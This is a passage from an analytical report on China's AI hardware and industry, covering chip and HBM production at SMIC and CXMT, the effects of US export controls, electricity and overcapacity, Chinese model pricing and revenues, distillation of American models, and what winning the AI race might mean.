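SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips separately. Patel and colleagues put it at a conservative 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) reports that Nikkei's sources put the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026. The same sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 within one or two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. Shilov's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025, but this includes 28-nanometre chips, which are much easier to make.

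Patel's estimate for 2025 is more than double Nikkei's, which affects whether SMIC has any spare capacity. At the yields in the example, 1.5 million accelerators in Epoch AI's mix would take at most about 8,600 wafers a month. If Huawei also sold 40 million phones with chips from SMIC, those would take about 10,000 more. That would leave plenty of wafers if China makes 60,000 a month but almost none if it makes 20,000, and Cambricon and the other Chinese designers need wafers too.

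Epoch AI assumes that memory is the tighter limit until 2028 and warns that its figures would be upper bounds if processor chips or packaging ran short first. This assumption looks right for 2026, but it might not hold if memory supply grows a lot, Nikkei's sources are correct and SMIC expands slowly.

### The memory problem

CXMT's main problem with HBM is yield. In June, the SemiAnalysis study *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimated that about 35 per cent of the individual memory chips worked and that 70 per cent of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 per cent. In October, Reuters' sources put the yield for HBM3E, a newer type, at 20 to 30 per cent. The Korean market leader, SK Hynix, gets around 70 per cent. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT planned to start limited production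 within two months despite the low yield, because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume at the end of November. Huawei already sells accelerators with its own brand of HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

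How fast supply grows depends on how many wafers CXMT gives to HBM. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. According to Wccftech's *China's Largest Memory Manufacturer CXMT Plans to Allocate a Large Chunk*, a Korean newspaper reported a plan for about 60,000, twice the SemiAnalysis figure for 2026. Even if the plan is real, poor yields would waste much of the capacity at first.

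Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and 11 times as much in 2028. China would be catching up very quickly, as it has in batteries and solar panels. But Huawei's total compute would rise only from about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's to 1 per cent, because Nvidia's chips will do more and more work with each gigabyte of memory. In an optimistic case for 2030, China's memory industry makes two million wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Epoch AI roughly calculates that Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, about 15 times its expected output in 2026 but at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

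Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data to and from memory, which matters a great deal when AI models generate answers. By this measure, its output using only Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028.

### CXMT's record year

CXMT's ordinary memory chips fall between solar panels and accelerators. They are hard to make, but they follow shared standards, so a computer maker can replace a Korean chip with a Chinese one without rewriting any software. In the third quarter of 2026 CXMT's revenue was ¥118.7 billion, 613 per cent more than a year earlier.

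Like other Chinese industries, CXMT relied on local government money and foreign technology. The city of Hefei, which later rescued the carmaker NIO, paid ¥14.4 billion of the ¥18 billion for the first phase in 2016. The technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed many of Qimonda's patents and said it had obtained 2.8 terabytes of its technical documents. It also hired former Qimonda engineers, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who could tell it which of the old designs were worth keeping. Even so, CXMT took nearly a decade to make an annual profit. At the end of 2025 it still had accumulated losses of about ¥36.7 billion, which few private investors would have tolerated.

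Most of the recent growth came from higher prices. AI data centres have caused a worldwide shortage of memory, and CXMT's average price rose by 68 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and by 57 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Wang and colleagues. In the second quarter, contract prices across the market rose another 58 to 63 per cent, according to TrendForce figures in Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). If CXMT's prices kept pace with the market, they were about 4.2 times as high by the middle of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Its revenue became 7.1 times as large, so the remaining factor of about 1.7 would have come from selling more chips, selling better ones and any price rises after June.

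CXMT's capacity grew from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to between 265,000 and 290,000 by the end of 2025. It makes DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, and sells it for only 5 to 10 per cent less than Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, attributed the company's growth to higher capacity, better yields and the memory shortage.

But Wang and colleagues estimate that a DDR5 chip of the same capacity costs CXMT over 30 per cent more to make than it costs the three leaders. Suppose a given amount of memory costs the leaders ¥100 and CXMT ¥130. At ¥450 they all make large profits. If the shortage ends and the price falls to ¥115, the leaders still make money and CXMT loses ¥15 on each sale. So CXMT has learned to make a good standard product in large volumes with state money, but not yet as cheaply as its rivals. Chinese solar panel makers,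 by contrast, were the cheapest producers well before their industry's profits collapsed.

The boom also gives CXMT a reason to avoid HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many usable bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. CXMT's prospectus for a stock-market listing intended to raise ¥29.5 billion does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to press the company to make more of it. That would help Huawei but require CXMT, which is partly state-owned, to give up some of its most profitable sales.

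### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies now say they can train large AI models without Nvidia chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the state-owned phone company China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, released in early December 2026, entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. By their specifications, these chips equal about 6,500 H100s. The model has 285 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses about 17 billion of them at a time. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance says it completed the main stage of training for its Seed-OSS series on Chinese chips, but does not say how many it used.

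These accounts come from Global Times and reflect the companies' own claims, which the companies know Beijing wants to hear. Still, China Telecom broadcast its training system live for three days in November, which would be an odd risk if the system didn't work. The software has evidently improved since DeepSeek gave up on training with Ascend chips in 2025. It is still unclear whether Chinese chips can train the most advanced models, and the list contains no flagship model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

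Some announcements are about running models, which is easier than training them. Z.ai tested its GLM-5.3-Flash model on 100,000 Chinese chips before release, processing 62 trillion tokens (pieces of text), according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). The test doesn't show which chips Z.ai used for training.

On 6 December Yan Junjie, the founder of the AI company MiniMax, gave his company's new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint in building it. A founder may prefer to blame hardware rather than his own team, but the remark appeared in a state newspaper article about the success of Chinese chips, which makes it more credible than the article's boasts. MiniMax has worked hard to use less computing power, and Yan said that M4 had become 55 times as efficient in two months.

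China's total computing power for AI was 2,592 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at the end of September, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the same article. If the figure refers to 16-bit numbers, as is usual in China, that is equivalent to about 2.6 million H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of nearly nine times as many in 2026.

### Whether export controls have helped Chinese chipmakers

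Critics of the export controls, including Nvidia's management, have long argued that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. Sales figures partly support this argument. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and its market share fell to 34 per cent. The five largest Chinese suppliers together had 47 per cent. In November Nvidia told investors to assume no data-centre revenue from China in the following quarter. Moore Threads, a small Chinese chip designer, had nearly 19 times as much revenue in the third quarter as a year earlier.

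Huawei also gets feedback from Chinese developers who have no alternative to its Ascend chips. They find faults in the software and report them, as American developers have done for Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest. The effect is recent, and developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it. Huawei has also built the 950 to support CUDA's programming model, which should make it easier to switch.

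Beijing has also been steering buyers away from Nvidia, so Chinese chipmakers would have had some protection even without US export controls.

The stronger objection is that a guaranteed market is worth little to a company that already sells everything it can make. In September 2026 Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller rivals raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent because memory had become more expensive, and Cambricon's sales later fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened. These companies are short of supply, in large part because of the controls on memory and machinery. Patel and colleagues calculated that if Huawei had enough HBM to match SMIC's processor chips, it could make over five million 910Cs in 2026. They favour strict controls and have been too pessimistic about Huawei before, so the figure is best read as a ceiling. But even if the true number were half as large, the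 memory rules would still be reducing Huawei's output by a million accelerators a year. In trade talks in 2025 Beijing asked Washington to relax the rules on HBM but, according to Patel and colleagues, did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC, which suggests that it also sees the memory rules as the most damaging.

Controls on selling chips to China help Huawei, but controls on selling memory and equipment to China currently hurt it considerably more. The balance may shift towards the end of the decade. High prices and assured customers give CXMT and SMIC reason to expand, and if memory becomes plentiful, a protected home market will let Huawei sell many more chips without competing with Nvidia. Roughly the same thing happened in batteries, but CATL's batteries were soon good enough to sell abroad, while Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's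 until at least 2030.

Chinese AI companies were on course to get computing power equal to about one million H100s from data centres abroad in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarised by ServerNews in October. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's entire output for the year. If the American rule of November works as intended, Huawei will gain customers it can't supply, and in the meantime those customers will lose more computing power than Huawei could have sold them.

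## Whether power, robots and cheap models can make up for weaker chips

Chinese AI companies will be short of good chips for several years. People who think China will keep up with the United States anyway usually expect electricity, machines and cheap AI models to make up the difference. The most detailed version of this view is Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which divides the technology behind AI into eight layers and converts market shares in each into a score from 0 to 4.

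| Layer | United States | Its allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Telecoms networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

China is strong in what goes into a data centre and in the devices that will use AI. In semiconductors, the United States on its own scores barely higher than China, and most of the allied lead over China comes from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and other allies. But the scores can't show whether strength in one layer makes up for weakness in another, since a country with spare power stations still needs accelerators to train a model.

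### Electricity

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). That year it added at least 450 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than three times France's total, while American companies added roughly 50. The capacity figures somewhat overstate China's lead, because most of its new capacity is solar, and over a year a Chinese solar farm produces only about an eighth of what it would at constant full power. Chinese planners want to add another 1,500 gigawatts by 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That would be 300 a year, less than in 2025 but about six times the recent American rate.

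Data centres need power day and night, so China's coal plants matter more to them than its solar farms. China has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run well under half the time. Largely because of this coal capacity, Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double what they project for the United States. Huawei's system built from 910C chips uses 2.5 times as much electricity as a leading Nvidia system for the same computing, so 280 gigawatts of Huawei's equipment would provide about as much computing as 110 gigawatts of Nvidia's. Goujon and colleagues think that would still be enough for China to match American computing power.

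China gained some of its skill at connecting large customers to the grid from heavy industry. Between 2007 and 2011 it added one to two million tonnes of aluminium-smelting capacity a year, which, according to Breakthrough Journal's *The Aluminum Tech Stack*, gave grid planners experience of building power stations and large connections. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours, so a million tonnes a year needs about 1.5 gigawatts around the clock, as much as one of today's largest data-centre sites.

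But China has too few accelerators to use this electricity. An Ascend accelerator needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the 1.5 million that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would need a little over 2 gigawatts. To use 280 gigawatts, China would need nearly 190 million of them.

### How much cheap power can offset

Cheap electricity could still help by making less efficient chips affordable to run. Suppose an American accelerator, with its share of servers and networking, costs $40,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts, while Chinese equipment that does the same amount of computing costs the same but draws 2.5 times as much power. Both run constantly for four years. The American operator pays $80 per megawatt-hour, and the Chinese operator pays either $80 or $40.

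| | American equipment, $80 power | Chinese equipment, $80 power | Chinese equipment, $40 power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Electricity over four years | $4,200 | $10,500 | $5,300 |
| Total | $44,200 | $50,500 | $45,300 |
| Electricity's share of the total | 10% | 21% | 12% |

Half-price power removes most of the disadvantage. To remove all of it, the Chinese operator would have to pay $32 for power, or 40 per cent of the American price. The example leaves out the additional cooling and wiring that Chinese data centres would need for the extra power.

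Electricity is such a small share of the cost that cheap power can't make up for expensive equipment. Even with free power, the Chinese operator would lose its advantage if it paid over about 10 per cent more than the American for equipment that did the same work. If Huawei's equipment cost 25 per cent more for the same work, free electricity would cover less than half of the difference. The prices in this example are invented, and cheaper equipment for the same work would change the answer. Still, the example shows why Chinese provinces can subsidise power for data centres generously without doing much about the shortage of chips.

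Inefficient chips are a bigger handicap outside China, where electricity is scarcer. Goujon and colleagues report that Huawei's attempts to sell small numbers of Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia had little success, mainly because those countries feared American retaliation. Even if that fear faded, the chips' extra electricity use would put buyers off.

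### Waiting for the American grid

The American problem with power is mostly delay. The International Energy Agency, cited by Yew and Wen, estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned that an "electron gap" with China threatens American leadership in AI. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk's companies would gain from faster permits and cheaper power, but the delays are real.

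Delay costs more than expensive power does. In the example above, equipment that loses value evenly over four years loses about $830 a month. If it sits in a warehouse for five months because the site has no grid connection, the owner loses as much as four years of electricity would cost. Developers try to avoid this by scheduling chips to arrive when power is available, but then they get their computing later.

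By the same arithmetic, doubling the price of power would raise American companies' total cost by less than 10 per cent. They can therefore afford to put gas turbines beside a data centre instead of waiting for the grid, as some already do, though turbine makers also have long backlogs. They can also build abroad. Companies have announced nearly 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in India alone since 2025, though some may never open. Goujon and colleagues expect American power supply to stay tight through 2030, but think new nuclear, geothermal and storage technology could change that in the following decade.

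Power shortages would have to be very severe to close the gap in computing. The chips Nvidia makes in 2026 will have about 26 times the total computing power of Huawei's. If a third of Nvidia's chips never got a grid connection, the rest would still have more than 17 times the computing power of Huawei's.

China also makes parts that American data centres need. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Yew and Wen that the United States makes too few transformers and imports many, including some from China. Japan and South Korea are preparing to make more grid equipment, which should reduce this dependence. Chinese batteries are harder to replace. Data centres use batteries to cover power cuts and to smooth the sharp swings in power demand that training causes. Musk's xAI has installed Tesla's Megapack batteries at its Memphis site, and Tesla told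 investors in 2025 that its energy business bought its battery cells from China.

Germanium may be a more serious dependency. The metal goes into the core of optical fibre, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium and restricted exports in 2023, soon after the first American chip controls. Beijing could slow American construction by restricting such materials, but that would not give Chinese developers any more computing power. Export restrictions are therefore more useful for bargaining than as a substitute for chips, and using them would also hurt Beijing, since foreign customers would look for other suppliers.

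### Who is paying for data centres

American companies also spend far more. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study, projects that Chinese companies will invest about ¥932 billion ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025. It puts American data-centre investment at around $800 billion.

A shortage of chips explains some of this. Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting them. A shortage of money is starting to matter too. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had ¥170 billion left in 2025 after paying for their investments, but they were ¥16 billion short in the first half of 2026. The spare cash of the five largest American spenders fell almost as sharply, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, and they borrowed $163 billion to cover the gap.

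Chinese companies rely more on bank loans and selling shares. The state could lend them more, as it did for solar factories, but Rhodium Group expects it to keep putting its money into chips. This is probably sensible, because a data centre without good chips has little value. It also means that China will still not make full use of its ability to build data centres quickly, one of its strengths.

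### Overcapacity as an advantage

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues that China's advantage in AI comes from the excess production that economists usually treat as its weakness. In her view, the contest will increasingly depend on who puts AI into everyday products. That takes cheap machines to run it on, software that firms update as they learn from use, and infrastructure such as charging points and smart roads. Excess production leads to price wars, which make the machines cheap and bring in more buyers.

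Cars are her main example. More than 60 per cent of the electric cars sold in China have features that can partly automate driving, often at no extra charge. Each car records what its sensors detect and how the driver reacts, which developers can use to improve the software. The price war therefore gives developers more data. Something similar may be starting with drones. At least 45 local governments have announced drone industrial parks, DJI has cut prices by more than 20 per cent in its Chinese online stores, and the delivery company Meituan has completed over 600,000 orders by drone.

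She notes that Chinese factories install about 280,000 industrial robots a year, roughly half the world total, and that Chinese firms make nearly 60 per cent of them. Chinese suppliers outsold foreign ones in China for the first time in 2024, according to Goujon and colleagues, and China's share of world robot exports has more than doubled since 2020.

Humanoid robots are a much smaller business, but China is a strong supplier of their parts. Morgan Stanley analysts, cited by Goujon and colleagues, estimate that 63 per cent of the companies in the supply chain are Chinese. Without Chinese components, Tesla's second-generation Optimus would cost about $131,000 to build instead of $46,000. Green Harmonic, a Suzhou company, sells precision gears for robot joints for about 30 per cent less than its leading foreign rivals, reportedly at the same quality.

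Robots also need the kinds of chip that China makes well. A humanoid may contain around 1,000 simple chips that manage power, read sensors and control motors. China had 40 per cent of the world's capacity to make such older chips in 2025, and Goujon and colleagues expect it to have about half by 2030. China is weaker at making the processors that run a robot's AI. Unitree, for example, has sold its G1 humanoid to researchers with an Nvidia processor.

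China is very likely to make most of the world's robot bodies, as it makes most of its drones. For now, Chinese manufacturing helps American robot makers too, since Tesla can buy the same gears and motors. Zhang's argument also depends on the claim that making and using so many machines will give China better AI to control them.

### What the machines have taught the models

There is little evidence so far that data from deployed machines has improved Chinese embodied AI. Zhang asserts that mass deployment speeds up the learning of China's robotics AI, but offers no measurement. Most of the 280,000 robots are arms that weld or move parts along a programmed path. A developer can learn very little from a million identical welds about how a robot should pick up an unfamiliar object, so the variety of the robots' tasks matters more than their number.

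Robot makers seem to agree that the software isn't ready. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that the industry was nearing its "ChatGPT moment" (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*). But he said this depended on breakthroughs in software and embodied intelligence that had not yet happened. His admission is more credible because he sells robots and has reason to sound optimistic.

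AI has brought measurable benefits in narrower uses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras feed an AI system that inspects products. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saves more than ¥1 million (about $140,000) a year. That is useful to the factory, but the saving is small, and spotting faults is a much simpler task than controlling a robot.

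Luong argues that such systems let firms work around the chip shortage. A firm can take a free model, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen series, and adjust it to a single task with its own data. This takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train a large model, and the adjusted model can run on modest hardware in the factory. The factory then produces more data, which improves the model. Luong points out that American export controls do nothing to stop this, since they target the computing used to train leading models.

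This is the strongest argument that China can manage with weaker chips, and it is probably right for inspection, maintenance and similar work. But the small models start from large ones, which take a great many accelerators to train. And Goujon and colleagues note that many of the tasks companies most want AI to do, such as long programming or research tasks, still need large models in data centres. Boullenois and colleagues report that even in Chinese manufacturing companies, 74 per cent of language model use is in marketing, services and operations. Use on the production line is growing fast from a low base.

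China also has less data than one might expect from its factories. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that the country's high-quality data were scattered and had become a leading obstacle to better models. Strict rules on personal data limit what companies can share with one another.

Cars may be where Zhang's argument works best, because drivers meet new situations every day and the cars can send the data back. But Tesla collects the same kind of data from millions of cars, mostly outside China. Carmakers also need accelerators to train on the data. If Chinese carmakers have ten times as many hours of driving video as they can process, more cars won't help. A good test would compare how often drivers have to take over from Chinese and foreign systems on the same roads, and check whether the companies with the most cars improve fastest.

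Selling these machines abroad is another difficulty. Goujon and colleagues think China's whole strategy depends on foreign markets, because its factories make more than the country can buy. Governments that worry about Chinese cameras and sensors in their cars, ports and power grids may keep the machines out. If they do, the overcapacity that Zhang regards as an advantage would lead to losses at home.

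### The price war among model developers

Chinese AI models are cheap for some of the same reasons as Chinese cars. The price war began in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model for about one yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu responded within weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its models free.

The price gap between Chinese and American models depends on which models are compared. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $25, about 89 times as much. However, the DeepSeek model is small and fast, while the Claude model is large. Luong gives a fairer comparison from January 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on a combined set of benchmarks. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens, about a quarter of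 GPT-5.2's $4.81.

The bank UBS, cited in TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026), estimates that Chinese developers charge programmers 10 to 20 per cent of foreign prices and still keep a gross margin of 20 to 40 per cent on those sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the model, before research and training costs. The developers can keep this margin at such low prices largely because their models use less computing for each answer.

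That efficiency is partly a result of the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese ones used tens of billions because their developers lacked the computing power to train anything bigger. Chinese developers have also found ways to use their computing power more efficiently. Moonshot reported that a change to the structure of its Kimi K3 model made training about 25 per cent more efficient for less than 2 per cent more computing.

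Chinese models are good for their price. Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023, and in their August 2026 comparison Kimi K3 ranked behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Many customers don't need the best models. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending by changing how it used models, including sending its engineers' work to cheaper Chinese models by default.

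### Small revenues

Heavy use has not brought Chinese developers much money. Boullenois and colleagues cite a count by the research firms Unique Research and Tech Buzz China, in which only four Chinese companies had products among the 100 AI applications with the highest annual recurring revenue. They earned $447 million of the $36.4 billion total, or 1.2 per cent.

This figure understates China's share. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money* (2025) explains that the figure dates from August 2025 and leaves out listed companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The researchers also had to estimate revenue, partly from how many visitors each product's website sent to payment services.

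Rhodium Group's newer estimates put the combined annual revenue of seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, at $10.7 billion, about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the figures in the table come from Phoenix's *Seven Chinese AI Developers Reach $10.7 Billion in Annual Revenue* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

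| Developer | Annualised revenue, 2026 | Gross margin | Company's value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | | 34 |
| ByteDance | $4 billion | | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | | |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | 163 |

Some of the Chinese companies are growing very quickly. Z.ai's revenue was about 20 times as high in August as in January. But the two American companies' combined revenue has more than quadrupled since August 2025, from about $24 billion a year, while cheap Chinese models have been spreading.

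Chinese consumers, companies and even state-owned enterprises pay little for software. Services, where AI currently earns money fastest, make up just over half of China's economy, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries. No Chinese company earns more than $1 billion a year from business software subscriptions, compared with 37 in the United States, according to Goujon and colleagues. The American companies can add AI to products their customers already pay for.

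Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can download and run them without paying the developer. This costs developers revenue when customers use their models through other companies. On one day in September 2026, companies other than Z.ai handled about three-quarters of the use of Z.ai's GLM-5 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026).

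Sinolytics reports that Chinese models process more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter. At a tenth of the price, four times the use would bring in 40 per cent as much revenue as the American models earn. If other companies handled three-quarters of that use, the Chinese developers would receive 10 per cent as much. Customers on OpenRouter are unusually sensitive to price, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so OpenRouter's figures overstate China's share of all use.

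Chinese companies have two ways round these problems. They can sell abroad, where customers pay more. Of the 23 highest-earning Chinese AI products, 19 make most of their money overseas, and MiniMax's share of revenue from abroad rose from 19 per cent in 2023 to over 70 per cent in 2025. They can also build AI into products Chinese customers do pay for. More than 20 Chinese carmakers have said they will put models such as DeepSeek's into their cars, and all the big Chinese phone brands have done something similar. Boullenois and colleagues think this could let China earn its money from AI through manufacturing. It might, but during a price war, buyers will probably expect the AI for free, as they already do with driver assistance.

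A subtler argument is that cheap Chinese models help China by hurting American developers. The consultancy Juniper, cited in ITPro's *Cheap Chinese AI models could spell trouble for US big tech*, warns that if customers switch to these models, American companies may not earn enough to pay for the data centres they are building with borrowed money. Chinese panel makers undercut Western solar firms in roughly this way. The American developers' rapid growth suggests that this isn't happening yet, but they have invested so much that even slower revenue growth would put them in trouble.

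### Distillation of American models

The quality of the cheap models may also depend on American ones through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own smaller model to produce similar ones. The smaller model learns some of the stronger one's skills without the experiments that went into developing them. Distillation is common everywhere and is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

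AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The review found that using American models to train Chinese ones has moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1's output at the time, so the 5,000 answers would have cost about $1,500 if each ran to 5,000 tokens. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

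An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. When American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

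The documents show that distillation is common, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, since the American government wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work. How much distillation helps probably varies between companies. It can teach a model to solve problems that a stronger one already solves, and it saves a great deal of computing. But it can't easily produce a model better than the one being copied, and the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it could discourage original work.

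If the American official is right, the cheap models get part of their quality from computing that American companies paid for, and Chinese developers would struggle to take the lead through distillation. If the Chinese developers are mostly right, they have found ways to get more from less computing, and these will still work if American companies cut off access to their models. A sudden stop to distillation would help settle the argument, because models that depended on it would fall behind. But American rules on rented chips tightened in November 2026, so if Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether they lacked answers from American models or American chips.

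## What the race is for, and how timing changes who gains

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean having the best model, spreading AI through the economy, producing weapons in quantity, or being able to cut off a rival's supplies. If Chinese models fall behind American ones in 2027, many people will conclude that the United States is winning, but that follows only if winning means having the best model. China's factories do little to help it build the best model, but they help a great deal with producing weapons and cutting off supplies.

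### The strongest models

In *2028* (2026), a policy paper, Anthropic names four fronts of competition: model capability, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It ranks capability highest because better models also bring customers and military advantages. It expects transformative AI by 2028, and thinks the United States could be 12 to 24 months ahead by then if it tightens its controls. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to restrict, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

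Manufacturing matters to the AI race mainly through chips. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15. Its scenario still puts China only three to six months behind through 2028, because the gap depends on how much compute goes into a single project. In the scenario, Beijing pools two-thirds of China's chips, or 10 per cent of the world's, while the largest American developer has 15 to 20 per cent. Beijing has shown no sign of pooling chips this way, so by the same reasoning the American lead should be larger.

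The group doubts that China could make up for fewer chips with more researchers, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people today, make progress only 25 times faster, so it thinks a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. But if speed rises smoothly with the number of researchers, the same figures imply that four times the talent would nearly double the pace (1,000^0.47 is about 25, and 4^0.47 is about 1.9). The group also doubts that China has such an advantage, since American laboratories recruit from all over the world.

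### Spreading AI through the economy

Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), thinks compute also determines who gets the most use out of AI. He treats AI systems as virtual employees. With about ten times as much compute as China, the United States can run about ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research.

An American advantage in compute matters less if Chinese models need less of it to do the same work. Suppose an American model uses five times as much compute per task as an equally capable Chinese one. With ten times the compute, the United States could then complete only twice as many tasks. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts China's share of new compute below 10 per cent, but thinks its laboratories need less.

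Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, argues in his Asia Society essay that the competition that matters is over AI adoption. He compares it to a race between platforms, which has no finish line and goes to whoever has the most developers and users. China's factories give it an advantage in robots and cheap devices, but software and office work, where AI earns the most money so far, depend very little on factories. Graylin cites World Bank data that AI could affect over 60 per cent of American jobs and about 40 per cent of Chinese ones. That gives the United States more to gain from adoption and more disruption to manage.

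### Weapons in quantity

Manufacturing matters most directly for making weapons. A US Navy intelligence estimate that became public in 2023 put the capacity of Chinese shipyards at about 23 million gross tons a year and that of American yards at under 100,000. CSIS researchers found that CSSC, a state-owned Chinese group, built more commercial shipping by tonnage in 2024 than all American yards had built since the Second World War.

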